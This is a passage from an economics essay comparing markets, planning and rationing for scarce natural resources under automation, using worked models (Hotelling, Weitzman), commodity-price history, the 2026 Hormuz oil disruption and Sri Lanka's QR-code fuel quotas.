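Planners also need to learn how much people want existing goods, and giving things away makes this harder. Israel's kibbutzim, small communities that traditionally owned property jointly and shared income equally, provide some evidence. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky describes how members wasted food and electricity when both were free. After kibbutzim began charging for them, members used less.

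This happened even though members had chosen communal life, knew each other and had strong shared ideals. A large society of strangers would probably waste more. But the size of the effect is hard to measure, because many kibbutzim also changed other things, including equal pay, and some members who stopped eating in the dining hall presumably cooked at home.

Charging for electricity also gave the kibbutz information that free provision had hidden. Suppose a household uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day when electricity is free and 20 when it has to pay. The last 10 must have been worth less to the household than the charge. A planner who saw only the free use would conclude that the household needed all 30. An AI that monitored every appliance might guess which 10 mattered least, but it would have more evidence if the household had to choose.

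The waste would hardly matter if electricity came from plentiful solar panels, and a rich automated society might sensibly ignore it, but it would matter a great deal if the electricity came from the last of the oil. Charging need not make access to essentials depend on wealth. A community can give everyone the same budget, or keep medical care free and charge for electricity, as many kibbutzim did when they reformed.

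### Honest reports

Sensors and AI could make it very hard to lie about a warehouse or a mine, but it would be much harder to check how badly somebody wants a house by the sea. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* also includes an experiment on false reporting, with 1,500 simulated users whose shares depended on the needs they claimed. Liars exaggerated their needs by 15% to 140%. With audits and penalties, lying left them worse off, on average, by about two-thirds of an average share. But the auditor already had a rough estimate of each user's true need, and everyone lied at once, so the experiment doesn't show what a single clever liar could gain.

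Planners can get honest reports without an audit. Suppose two clinics want the same scanner, which is worth 10 points to the first and 7 to the second. The clinic that claims the higher value gets the scanner and pays the amount the other claimed. If both are honest, the first clinic pays 7 points and gains 3. If the second claims 12 instead, it wins but pays 10 points for a scanner worth 7 to it, so it has no reason to lie. This works only if the clinic could have spent the points on something else it wanted. A more intelligent planner may run such a scheme better, but the scheme would still need budgets and something very like a price.

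### Agreeing on aims

Even with complete data and honest reports, people may disagree about how a resource should be used. Suppose three equally large groups must decide whether to use a copper deposit for scanners, use it for vehicles, or leave it in the ground. The first group prefers scanners, then vehicles, then leaving it. The second prefers vehicles, then leaving it, then scanners. The third prefers leaving it, then scanners, then vehicles. Two of the three groups prefer scanners to vehicles, two prefer vehicles to leaving the copper, and two prefer leaving it to making scanners. Whatever the planner chooses, a majority would prefer another option.

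A more intelligent planner might propose a compromise, discover more copper or show that one group has its facts wrong. If the groups still disagree, the planner can't calculate the right answer, because that depends on whose wishes should count for more. As the Cosmos Institute puts it, a "reward function can't evaluate its own weights". According to Human Progress' *AI Can’t Replace Free Markets*, the economist Leo Schlichter proposes that an AI system should plan within ecological limits and take people's views through participatory dashboards. A dashboard could record the three rankings, but someone would still need a rule for choosing between them.

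The people who control the planning system would have a great advantage in choosing those weights. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can become political power, particularly if the same organizations also control the information people see. A government could use an AI capable of dividing oil fairly to withhold oil from its opponents. This is perhaps the strongest objection to planning by very capable machines, and it becomes stronger as the machines improve, because officials would depend less on people who might refuse to cooperate.

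### The politics behind a market price

Markets in natural resources depend on political decisions, which affect prices but cannot be derived from them. Before fishers can trade the right to catch cod, somebody has to set the total catch and decide who holds the first rights and whether owners may sell them to a foreign fleet. Before a company can sell oil, the law has to settle whether the oil belongs to the landowner or the state.

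Radio frequencies are also a limited natural resource. US officials have decided which ones phone companies can use and which to keep for aircraft and the armed forces, under three different methods of awarding licences. For decades the government chose broadcasters by holding hearings on who deserved a licence. In the 1980s it gave out many mobile-phone licences by lottery. The economist John McMillan described how one little-known group won the licence for Cape Cod and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Since 1994 the government has auctioned licences, so the public gets much of what the licences are worth.

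A society could treat copper the same way by voting on how much to mine, reserving some for hospitals and selling the rest, with an equal dividend for everyone. A market system would still need a political decision on how much copper to leave in the ground, and planners would still need some way to choose which 40 of the 80 people who want a vehicle should get one. Using a price to make that choice takes much less information than an official would need.

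## Does automation make natural resources cheaper or dearer?

Automation will change the prices of natural resources, whether a market or a planner's computer sets them, but it isn't obvious whether they will rise or fall. Robots make mining cheaper, which ought to lower the price of metals, but building and running the robots also takes metal. With cod, better robots only raised the scarcity rent, because the permitted catch stayed the same. Owners of oil and ore can also choose when to sell, so today's price depends partly on the prices they expect later.

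### Selling now or later

The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out the effect of this choice in "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources" (1931). At 10% interest, waiting a year to sell a barrel of oil pays only if the profit on it rises by at least 10%. If owners expected a bigger rise, they would all hold oil back and push up today's price, while a smaller expected rise would lead them all to sell now and push it down. The market settles when they expect the profit to rise by exactly 10%. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) gives the general rule that price minus marginal cost must rise at the rate of interest. Marginal cost is the cost of extracting one more unit, so this difference is the scarcity rent.

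Suppose many small owners have 100 barrels between them, which they will sell over two periods. In each period the price is 100 minus the number of barrels sold. Extraction costs 20 a barrel, and interest is 10% per period. For buyers to take exactly 100 barrels in total, the two prices have to add up to 100. If R is the rent in the first period, then

(20 + R) + (20 + 1.1R) = 100, so R = 28.57.

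The first price is therefore 48.57 and the second is 51.43.

If robots extract the oil at no cost, the equation becomes R + 1.1R = 100, so the rent rises to 47.62, which is also the first price. Extraction costs fall by 20, but buyers save less than 1 in the first period and pay slightly more in the second. The two prices still have to add up to 100 because the robots haven't added any oil. In first-period money, the robots save about 1,912 in extraction costs, and the owners' total rent rises by 1,905.

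Cheap extraction can also enlarge the usable stock, because owners start pumping from wells that used to be unprofitable. If the stock grows to 140 barrels, the two prices add up to only 60, and the first price falls to 28.57. With 200 barrels, oil becomes a free good.

| | First price | Second price | Rent per barrel, first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 barrels, extraction costs 20 | 48.57 | 51.43 | 28.57 |
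| 100 barrels, free extraction | 47.62 | 52.38 | 47.62 |
| 140 barrels, free extraction | 28.57 | 31.43 | 28.57 |
| 200 barrels, free extraction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger stock reduces the owners' total rent from 4,762 with 100 barrels to 4,000 with 140. As a group they would do better to agree not to look for more oil, although each owner would still gain by secretly finding some.

Automation may also raise demand. If the price in each period were 140 minus the quantity sold, the 140 barrels would initially sell for 66.67 each, well above the original price. A boom would probably raise interest rates too. At 50% interest, the owners of 100 barrels that cost nothing to extract would sell more of them immediately, for 40 each, and later buyers would pay 60. So robots make oil much cheaper only if they add to the usable stock faster than they add to demand. Fast growth can also make oil cheap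 now but more expensive for people who need it later.

### When chairs become cheap

Hotelling's rule takes demand as given, but what people will pay for a scarce resource depends partly on what they spend on everything else. Song Zichen's *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* models this link with three goods. Robots make the first, which could be chairs. The second, such as building plots with a sea view, is in fixed supply. The third is a general resource that people can either enjoy directly or turn into chairs. It is easiest to think of this resource as energy and measure every price in it.

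The model assumes that people spend c units on plots for every unit of energy they enjoy directly, where c is a constant. If there are 100 units of energy and chair-making uses E of them, people enjoy the other 100 − E. Total spending on plots is therefore

rent = c × (100 − E).

Paying rent doesn't use up any of the 100 units, because the money goes to the plots' owners, who spend it. Suppose c is 1. If chairs take 60 units, the rent is 40. If automation cuts the 60 units to 10, the rent rises to 90, although the plots haven't changed.

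But cheaper chairs don't always reduce spending on chairs. Suppose people used to buy 60 chairs at 1 unit each, and the price falls to a sixth of a unit. If they still buy 60, they spend 10. If they buy 360, they spend 60 as before, and the rent stays at 40. If they buy 480, they spend 80, and the rent falls to 20.

Whether rents rise or fall depends on how quickly people tire of chairs. Suppose a unit of energy now makes twice as many chairs. If people kept spending the same amount on chairs, they would have twice as many. If one more chair were then worth less than half as much to them as before, the last unit of energy they spent on chairs would bring less benefit than it used to. They would move some of their spending elsewhere, including to plots, and rents would rise. If one more chair were still worth more than half as much, they would spend more on chairs, and rents would fall.

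Song calls this the curvature test. Relative curvature is the percentage by which the value of one more chair falls when the number of chairs rises by 1%. In an economy of identical people, more productive robots raise the price of a plot if curvature is above one and lower it if curvature is below one. In simulations that made robots 100,000 times as productive, the price rose from about 2.8 to 9.9 when curvature was 1.8, stayed at 3.3 when it was exactly one, and fell from 3.8 to almost nothing when it was 0.6.

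This is a problem for Musk's argument, which needs people's wants for material goods to level off. If they do, curvature is high, and people will use the resources they save on chairs to bid against each other for land. The more right he is about chairs, the harder it becomes to allocate sea views without a price. In the example, though, total rent can't exceed 100, even if chairs cost nothing.

In the model, when c is 1, the share of the plots each person uses is the average of their share of plot ownership and their share of all other purchasing power. Suppose a factory owner has 20% of the plots and 80% of the other purchasing power, and a farmer has the rest of both. Each uses half of the land. If a reform then divides ownership of the plots equally, the factory owner uses 65% and the farmer 35%. Land use becomes less equal because the farmer's larger landholding had offset their smaller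 share of other purchasing power.

If the factory owner had started with 80% of both, the same reform would have reduced their use from 80% to 65%. This case seems more likely under full automation, since people with factory profits can buy land. Equal claims to land would then still help most people, but they could hurt someone who owned only land.

These results come from a model whose simulations check the mathematics but use no data on real rents. The model fits land with sea views much better than oil or copper, because living on a plot doesn't use it up and the robots don't need it to make chairs. If each chair contained copper, buying 360 chairs instead of 60 would require six times as much copper. The same surge in buying that kept land rents down would therefore push up the price of copper.

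### What prices have done since 1900

Farming and mining were partly automated during the twentieth century, as machines replaced most of the muscle work. If saving labour were enough to make resources cheap, their prices should have fallen steadily.

Some natural resources have become cheaper over the long run and others dearer. Jacks (2013), in *From Boom to Bust*, compared the inflation-adjusted prices of 40 commodities. Things that people grow, such as grain, mostly became cheaper, while oil and natural gas became dearer. Among metals, copper has trended upwards since 1950, while aluminium, iron ore, lead and zinc have fallen over the long run. In an update covering 42 commodities up to 2023, Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, estimated that inflation-adjusted prices as a whole had risen slowly, by 41% since 1900 (0.28% a year) and by 47% since 1950 (0.53% a year).

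Whether natural resources have become cheaper or dearer depends on which goods the price index includes and how it weights them. An earlier study by Cashin and McDermott found prices falling by about 1% a year, but it left out energy. Jacks weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975. Using recent values would give the most weight to the commodities whose prices had risen most, and equal weights would make rye count as much as oil.

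Wages rose several-fold over the same period, so an hour's work buys far more copper than it did in 1900, even after a 41% rise in price. Someone who had lost their wage would not benefit from this.

Prices also rise and fall around their trend for decades at a time. Jacks attributes these cycles to periods when large countries industrialize and build cities faster than mines can expand. High prices then encourage exploration and new methods, and prices drop back to their trend or below it. Anyone who looks at only ten or twenty years of prices can mistake a cycle for a trend.

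A bet made in 1980 had this weakness. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources, accepted a challenge from the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they bet on $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in real terms after ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

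Simon would not have won so clearly in other years. Hannah Ritchie reran the bet for every decade since 1900 in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) and found that each man would have won about half the time. Even in the 1980s, Ehrlich would have won on nickel and chromium if the bet had ended a year earlier. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner (2025) found that Simon would have led for the first 99 years of a single bet starting in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900. The starting date matters as much as the end date. Jacks puts the trend in commodity prices 16% higher in 2023 than in 1975, but Kirchner notes that Jacks's index was lower in 2024 than in 1980.

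Ritchie still sides with Simon, because the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, at fairly similar real prices. *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, a broader study by Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues, also supports Simon's view. It examined 48 minerals from 1957 to 2015 and found a reliable price trend in almost none of them. It also compared reserves, the deposits that companies could profitably mine at the time, with yearly production. The typical mineral had about 50 years' worth of reserves throughout the period, even though production kept growing. Companies apparently look for new deposits when they need them, so the 50-year figure reflects how far ahead they plan more than how much metal exists.

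A resource can become expensive after decades of flat or falling prices. Suppose a tonne of metal sells for 100, of which 90 is the cost of mining and 10 is scarcity rent. If mining costs fall by 1% a year and the rent rises by 3%, the price falls for 28 years, to about 91, then returns to 100 after 52 years and reaches 225 after a century. The price never exceeds 100 in the first fifty years, so someone who studied only that period could wrongly conclude that the metal will stay cheap. Full automation would shorten the period of falling prices, because mining costs can't fall below zero, and once they are close to it only the rent is left to move the price.

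There are some signs that prices have recently started to rise. The writer Brian Potter looked at more than a hundred commodities and found that minerals had tended to get slightly cheaper over the long run, but that prices in recent decades have been more likely to rise (quoted in *(Roughly) Daily*). In October 2026 the World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026 as Global Shocks* (2026) forecast that metals would cost 25% more in 2026 than in 2025, with aluminium, copper and tin at record prices. It cited demand from data centres, electric vehicles and renewable energy, so AI is already helping to push these prices up.

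But much of the rise had other causes. The World Bank's *Metal prices surge as supply pressures intensify* (2026) describes disruption at Indonesia's Grasberg copper mine, the conflict in the Middle East and China's cap on its aluminium output. The World Bank expected iron ore to become cheaper because new mines were opening, and in October it forecast that metal prices would fall by 3% in 2027. The records also aren't adjusted for inflation. A single year is weak evidence about the long run.

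### When a limited resource holds back growth

The rest of the economy can keep growing even when a resource becomes very expensive. Whether it does depends on how easily people can replace the resource with machines or other materials, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. For machines and metal, this is the percentage rise in the ratio of machines to metal used when metal becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines.

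Suppose an economy produces everything from M machines and R units of metal a year. It starts with one machine, one unit of metal a year and an output of 1. Robots keep building more machines, but the supply of metal never changes.

| Elasticity | Output | With 100 machines | With 10,000 machines | Metal owners' share of income, with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2MR/(M + R) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 99% |
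| 1 | √(MR) | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | ((√M + √R)/2)² | 30.25 | 2,550 | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and metal is 0.5, output approaches 2 but never reaches it as robots build more machines, and nearly all the income goes to the people who own the metal. If the elasticity is 2, metal hardly matters, and 100 machines would produce an output of 25 even without any metal.

Oil is a harder case than metal, because its supply can't stay steady for ever. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, and separately Joseph Stiglitz, worked out the consequences in 1974. If the elasticity of substitution between oil and machines is below one, a fixed stock of oil can support only a finite total output over all time, unless better technology keeps reducing the oil that each product needs. If the elasticity is above one, the economy can eventually manage without oil.

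If the elasticity of substitution between machines and oil is exactly one, consumption can hold steady forever without better technology, provided the machines' share of income is larger than the oil's. Full automation would make this condition much easier to meet. Suppose workers now receive 60% of income, owners of machines 30% and owners of resources 10%. If machines took over all the work, their owners would receive 90% and resource owners would still receive 10%. But the result assumes that machines never wear out. Because real machines do, and replacing them takes more oil, technology would also have to keep improving.

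Natural resources play little part in most recent models of AI and growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls a kind of work a "bottleneck" if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work keeps growing or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy and growing food. He shows that computers eventually take part in all such work, and that output then grows as fast as computing capacity. However, he assumes that this capacity, which for physical work includes energy, can grow without limit. He cites an estimate that it could rise from 10²¹ to 10⁵⁴ operations a second, but the energy that reaches the Earth couldn't power that much computing.

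*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds physical work that machines can't do. Its point about wages concerns human workers, so it would no longer apply under full automation, but its growth formula also applies to a fixed supply of metal. If the elasticity is one and metal earns 10% of income, output grows 90% as fast as computing. When computing grows by 20% a year, output grows by 18%. The price of metal also rises by 18% a year, because its supply is fixed and it keeps earning 10% of a growing income. People on fixed incomes who need metal are soon unable to buy it, even though the economy is growing quickly.

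A resource can also lose value while its quantity stays the same. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* compares two economies with a limited amount of computing hardware. In the first, demand for what the computers produce is constant and better technology gets more out of each chip, so the owners' rent falls from 64 to almost nothing. In the second, the hardware limits output to less than people want, so the rent rises from 446 to 607. Whether copper behaves more like the first or the second depends on whether engineers can keep making products that need less of it.

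Growth in demand can bring even a distant limit close. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models energy use growing by 15% a year with AI and by 2% a year without it. The world would take about 40 years to reach the million watts per person that Shulman described if energy use grew at 15%, and about 300 years at 2%. These timings are only illustrations, because the 15% is an assumption and the model keeps it constant even as fuels run out. In the model, slower growth delays the exhaustion of oil, coal, gas and uranium but doesn't prevent it, and solar power and fusion then have to supply all the energy.

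### Scrap, poor ores, the seabed and asteroids

Automation could make resources cheaper by increasing their supply, and recycling is the easiest place to start. Robots could take over the sorting and dismantling, and melting down scrap aluminium takes only about a twentieth of the energy needed to make new metal.

Recycling is limited by the delay before metal in use becomes scrap. If products last 25 years and recyclers recover 90% of the metal, scrap can meet 90% of demand in an economy that isn't growing. If demand grows by 3% a year, scrap can meet only 43%, because demand roughly doubles over those 25 years. At 15% a year, scrap can meet less than 3%, and perfect sorting by robots would barely raise that share.

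Poorer ores contain much more metal in total than rich ones. If robots halve the cost of digging up and crushing a tonne of rock, a mine can work ore half as rich for roughly the same cost per tonne of copper. Supply can therefore grow gradually, without any need to mine ordinary rock. But labour isn't the only cost. According to S&P Global (2026), the price of sulphur tripled to more than $1,000 a tonne in the second quarter of 2026. This raised costs for some copper and nickel producers, which use acid made from sulphur to dissolve metal out of ore, and automating their mines would not have prevented the increase.

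Extracting copper from ordinary rock is still far too expensive. Even on the generous assumptions used earlier, each tonne of copper would take about 33 million kilowatt-hours. At 5 cents each, the electricity alone would cost nearly $1.7 million. At a round copper price of $12,000 a tonne, electricity would have to become more than a hundred times cheaper for its cost to fall to the price of the metal.

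Mining the deep seabed is closer to being practical. Parts of the Pacific floor, four kilometres or more below the surface, are covered with potato-sized lumps of mineral called nodules. They typically contain about 1.3% nickel and 1.1% copper, a higher share of copper than the ore from many mines on land. At $15,000 a tonne for nickel and $12,000 for copper, a tonne of nodules holds about $330 worth of the two metals, plus some cobalt and manganese. To make a profit, a company has to lift, ship and refine the nodules for less than their total value. Robots could well make lifting cheaper, but they would reduce the cost of refining by less. They also couldn't replace the nodules, which grow by only a few millimetres in a million years, or the animals that live on them.

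Bastani, Banks and apparently Musk ultimately rely on asteroids as the source of natural resources. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back 121.6 grams of an asteroid in 2023 for more than $1 billion, or over $8 million a gram. That was a scientific expedition, so it isn't a fair estimate of what mining would cost. But even if a company could bring metal back to Earth for $1,000 a kilogram, asteroid copper would cost more than 80 times the price of copper on Earth. Platinum, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram, might be worth mining at that cost.

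Full automation could change this calculation more than any of the others. If robots in space could make more robots, fuel and refineries from what they mined there, very little would have to be launched from Earth, and launch costs would stop mattering. Until then, the machines for mining in space would have to be built from metal mined on Earth.

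## Oil: do prices or rations reach those who need fuel most?

Shortages can begin much faster than new mines can open. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the fighting soon cut off much of the oil shipped from the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. Governments had to decide whether to let fuel prices rise or limit what each driver could buy. Supporters of higher prices say they direct fuel to those who need it enough to pay, while supporters of rationing reply that the fuel goes to those with the most money.

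In a 1974 working paper, *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, the economist Martin Weitzman used a model to work out when each side is right. He published a revised version in 1977.

### Four drivers and eighty litres

The model takes the total supply as fixed and assumes that each person wants

x = A − Bλp + ε

litres of fuel at a price of p. A is the same for everyone. The last term, ε, is the person's need. It measures how many litres more or less than average they would buy if everyone had the same income. The Greek letter λ stands for the marginal utility of income, which is how much an extra unit of money matters to the person. Its average is 1, and it is higher for the poor. Someone with a λ of 1.5 reacts to a price of 10 as an average person would react to a price of 15. B is the number of litres by which an average person cuts back when the price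 rises by one.

Ideally, everyone would get the average amount, adjusted up or down for their own need, which is what they would buy if incomes were equal. Weitzman judges each method by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal.

An equal ration ignores needs, so each person's gap is ε and the average squared gap is the variance of needs. A price does respond to needs, but it also responds to income. A poor person buys Bp(λ − 1) litres less than the ideal, and a rich person buys more than the ideal by the same formula. Squaring and averaging those gaps gives B²p² times the variance of λ. So prices do better than equal rations when

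V(needs) > B²p² × V(marginal utility of income).

Suppose B is 1, the price is 10 and the variance of needs is 50. If the variance of the marginal utility of income is 0.25, the right-hand side is 25, which is less than 50, so prices work better. If that variance is 1, the right-hand side is 100, which is more than 50, so rations work better.

As an example, four drivers share 80 litres. Two need 7 litres more than average and two need 7 litres less, so the variance of needs is 49. In each pair, one driver is rich and one is poor. Under moderate inequality, λ is 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor. Under severe inequality, the values are 0 and 2, so the rich don't care what they pay. With an A of 30, the market-clearing price is 10 in both cases.

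| Litres for each driver | Ideal | Equal ration | Price, moderate inequality | Price, severe inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need, rich | 27 | 20 | 32 | 37 |
| High need, poor | 27 | 20 | 22 | 17 |
| Low need, rich | 13 | 20 | 18 | 23 |
| Low need, poor | 13 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Average squared gap | 0 | 49 | 25 | 100 |

Under moderate inequality, the poor driver who needs a lot of fuel gets more from the market than from the ration. Under severe inequality, that driver gets 17 litres from the market, while a rich driver who needs little gets 23.

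Nobody can directly observe people's needs or how much they value money, so Weitzman restated the condition in terms of what they buy. If needs are unrelated to income, prices do better than rations when differences among people with the same income account for more than half of the variance in purchases. For the four drivers, that share is 66% under moderate inequality and 33% under severe inequality.

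Weitzman notes in a footnote that rations become more effective relative to prices as the price rises, because differences in income then matter more. Under moderate inequality, cutting the four drivers' supply from 80 litres to 64 raises the price to 14, at which point the two methods work equally well, and rations work better if supply is cut any further. A society could therefore reasonably use prices in a mild shortage and switch to rations in a severe one.

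Full automation would end wages but could leave incomes equal or very unequal, and whether prices or rations work better depends on which. If everyone received the same income, λ would be the same for everyone and prices would match the ideal exactly. If a few people owned the robots and everyone else lived on small payments, the variance of λ would be large and rations would get more fuel to those who needed it.

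### Revenue, resale and two-tier prices

The condition does not account for how the revenue is used. At a price of 10, the four drivers pay a total of 800. Weitzman warns that the use of this revenue "might just be the most relevant consideration of all", since it could relieve flood victims or end up in an oil billionaire's bank account. An equal dividend would give each driver 200, which means far more to the poor than to the rich. It would also narrow the differences in λ, so prices would work better at getting fuel to those who need it most.

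Resale is harder to judge. Weitzman accepts that people are better off by their own judgement if they are allowed to sell their rations, but his measure counts only who gets the fuel, so it can show a loss when a poor driver sells. He admits that the measure conflicts with standard welfare economics but, like Tobin, defends it for essentials such as food and medical care. Unlike fuel for a weekend drive, fuel for an ambulance or a heater is arguably essential too.

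Weitzman also compares only the two simplest methods, a single price and a single ration. A government could instead charge a low price for the first few litres and a higher one after that. Both simple methods are special cases of such a schedule, so the best schedule can't do worse than either, but he thought these schedules were hard to run. That objection is much weaker now that a computer can track every driver's purchases.

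The choice of measure seems to matter less than the assumption of a fixed supply. The 1974 version judged each method by how much people valued the fuel they received, giving more weight to those for whom money mattered more, and it led to the same condition. But if supply isn't fixed, a high price can bring extra oil to market, which a ration can't do.

### American petrol queues

In the 1970s the United States held down the price of petrol without giving drivers a personal ration, so it used neither of Weitzman's methods. President Richard Nixon froze prices in August 1971, and price controls on oil lasted longer than most others. After Arab producers cut their supplies in October 1973, the government also told companies how to divide fuel among their customers, largely according to what each customer had bought in an earlier year. Drivers wanted more petrol than was available at the controlled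 price, so they queued.

Allocating fuel according to past purchases worked badly when habits changed. In 1979 many Americans cancelled holiday trips for fear of running out, so rural stations had petrol to spare while city stations ran out. Frech and Lee (1987), in *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets*, estimated the cost of this kind of misallocation. Some states tried to shorten the queues by letting cars with odd-numbered plates fill up only on odd dates and the rest only on even ones. In 1974 the federal government printed 4.8 billion ration coupons but never issued them.

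The economists Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie used the controls to estimate how much drivers valued their time. In the spring of 1980, motorists could queue for cheap petrol or pay more at a station with no queue, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Value of Time* (2024). If the cheap station saves a driver $2 on a tank and the wait is 15 minutes, a driver who queues must value an hour at $8 or less, and one who drives past must value it at $8 or more. From the choices of 170 drivers at neighbouring stations, the economists estimated that drivers valued their time at about 78% of their gross wage.

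At that rate, someone earning $10 an hour would wait up to 15 minutes to save $2, while someone earning $40 an hour would wait less than four minutes. A queue therefore tends to favour people on low wages, which may be why price controls appeal to governments that worry about the poor. It also favours drivers with big tanks, who save more each time they wait. The sample was small, though, and drivers may have had other reasons for choosing a station.

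Even the drivers who got cheap petrol gained less than they seemed to. They had to queue for it, and because every visit involved a wait, they bought more fuel each time, which was an inconvenience in itself. *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) estimates that the queuing and the inconvenience together cost drivers the equivalent of $1.16 for every dollar that the controls transferred to them from sellers.

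A queue for cheap fuel would be even less useful under full automation. People without jobs would have no wage to set the value of their time, so waiting would no longer separate the low-paid from the high-paid. They would also have more free time, so they would queue longer for the same amount of fuel.

### The oil lost in 2026

Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a fifth of what the world used. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly oil-importing governments, calls the war's disruption of supply the largest in the history of the oil market. According to *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, by mid-November the IEA had put the total loss at 2.8 billion barrels. That is about 27 days of world consumption.

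The disruption was political. The oil was still in the ground, and robots that could drill more wells in the Gulf would not have made the strait any safer. Buyers elsewhere still had to share a smaller supply, as they would have if the wells had run dry.

Emergency stocks filled part of the gap. In March the IEA announced the largest coordinated release in its history. Before the war, its members' governments held roughly 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, less than half of the oil lost by November. gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026) reported that renewed fighting in August drained inventories again.

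By autumn the shortage was easing. In November, Waters's *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out* reported IEA figures showing that world stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October, their first increase since June. Flows through the strait had recovered to 11.8 million barrels a day, but the Gulf's total oil exports were still 26% below their pre-war level. The IEA expected world supply in 2026 to be 4.8 million barrels a day lower than in 2025, a drop of about 4.5%. Diesel remained the main worry, partly because attacks on Russian infrastructure had also reduced Russia's exports.

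The recovery was still fragile in December. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said several tankers struck sea mines in the strait on the first two days of the week (Pan, 2026, *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount*), and Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose to about $95 a barrel. On 3 December it fell back to $93.18, below its wartime peak of $115, according to Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist And Middle East* (2026). Oil then cost roughly 30% more than before the war.

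High prices helped bring some of the missing oil to market. Some tanker owners crossed the strait at night with their location systems and phones switched off, then transferred their cargo to other ships waiting at a safe distance. The Associated Press, quoted by Ship & Bunker, gives these shuttles and the pipelines around the strait as one reason prices didn't rise further. Owners take such risks because a cargo is worth so much when it arrives, and rationing fuel to drivers in Colombo would not give them that incentive.

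More lasting alternatives are expensive but affordable. Companies are building or considering bypass pipelines that could carry about 7 million barrels a day and would add around $2 to the cost of exporting each barrel, according to SANA's *IEA calls Hormuz crisis biggest energy supply shock on record* (2026), a summary from Syria's state news agency. Buyers are also looking for ways to use less oil. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, told Evans (2026), in *IEA*, that the crisis was "turbocharging" electrification. The IEA projects that oil demand will fall from 102 million barrels a day in 2025 to 85 million in 2050 if governments adopt the protective measures they are considering, but rise to 114 million with only the policies already in force. The difference suggests that much of today's oil demand has substitutes, although switching to them takes decades.

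### Sri Lanka's QR codes

By the time the International Energy Agency (IEA) expanded its list of government responses, 109 countries had taken measures to save energy or help consumers. Sri Lanka had tried nearly every kind of measure.

Sri Lankans had been through a worse shortage in 2022, when the country ran out of foreign currency to pay for imports. Queues stretched for kilometres and drivers slept in their cars, according to *From queues to competition*, a column in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily FT. That summer the government gave each registered vehicle a QR code, which filling stations scanned to deduct fuel from a weekly quota. The first quotas were 4 litres for a motorcycle, 5 for a three-wheeled taxi and 20 for a car.

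The government used QR codes again in 2026. In July it kept the quotas unchanged, according to Daily Mirror's *QR code fuel issuance system to continue; no change to quota*. On 25 August the cabinet spokesman, Nalinda Jayatissa, announced that the system would stay while the Middle East remained unstable. On 1 September he said it was still in force, according to the Sri Lankan news site Ada.

A quota for each vehicle differs from Weitzman's equal ration for each person. A household with two cars gets two quotas, while one with no vehicle gets nothing directly, though it may benefit if buses keep running. Daily FT's *QR fuel distribution to continue* (2026) reports that the government also gave priority to essential sectors. That protects some of the people with the greatest needs but leaves private motorists to bear more of the shortage.

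Sri Lankan drivers needed both money and a quota to buy petrol. According to the Daily Mirror's *Why Are Fuel Prices Rising in Sri Lanka?*, the price of ordinary petrol rose 48% within twelve weeks, from 293 rupees a litre to 434. The limit on how much drivers could buy was probably money for poor drivers and the quota for rich ones.

Jayatissa reported that petrol use had fallen by 9% and diesel use by 10% since the QR system began, and he called the reduction relatively limited. We can't tell from these figures whether the quotas saved any fuel. American studies suggest that a 10% rise in the price of petrol cuts consumption by about 2% to 3%. At that rate, a 48% rise would cut it by 8% to 11%, which could account for the whole fall in petrol use. Sri Lankans are poorer than Americans and may react more strongly to price rises. But without the quotas, the government might have had to raise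 prices further.

It is also unclear whether the quotas ended the queues. In July the government planned to let drivers fill up on alternate days according to their number plates, as American states did in the 1970s. Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Introduces Odd-Even Number Plate System to Manage Fuel Distribution* (2026) described the aim as bringing order to fuel queues. If drivers were still queuing, either the quotas exceeded the fuel available or stations were receiving it at the wrong times.

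There is even less evidence about black markets. Ada reported that the state oil company would act against anyone who misused the codes, but not how many people misused them. Drivers had the same reason to trade as the ten fuel users had when resale was banned.

Sri Lanka also subsidized fuel. By June the government had nearly spent an allocation of 57 billion rupees, according to Daily Mirror's *Treasury and CPC weigh options on fuel prices as Rs. 57 Bn*. In late September, with oil prices rising again, ministers considered another 41 billion rupees for the next three months (Daily FT, *Cabinet to decide on Rs. 41 b worth fuel subsidy today*, 2026). The cabinet approved it as a payment of 70 rupees to retailers for every litre of diesel they sold (Daily FT, *Govt. to pay Rs. 70 a litre to diesel retailers*, 2026).

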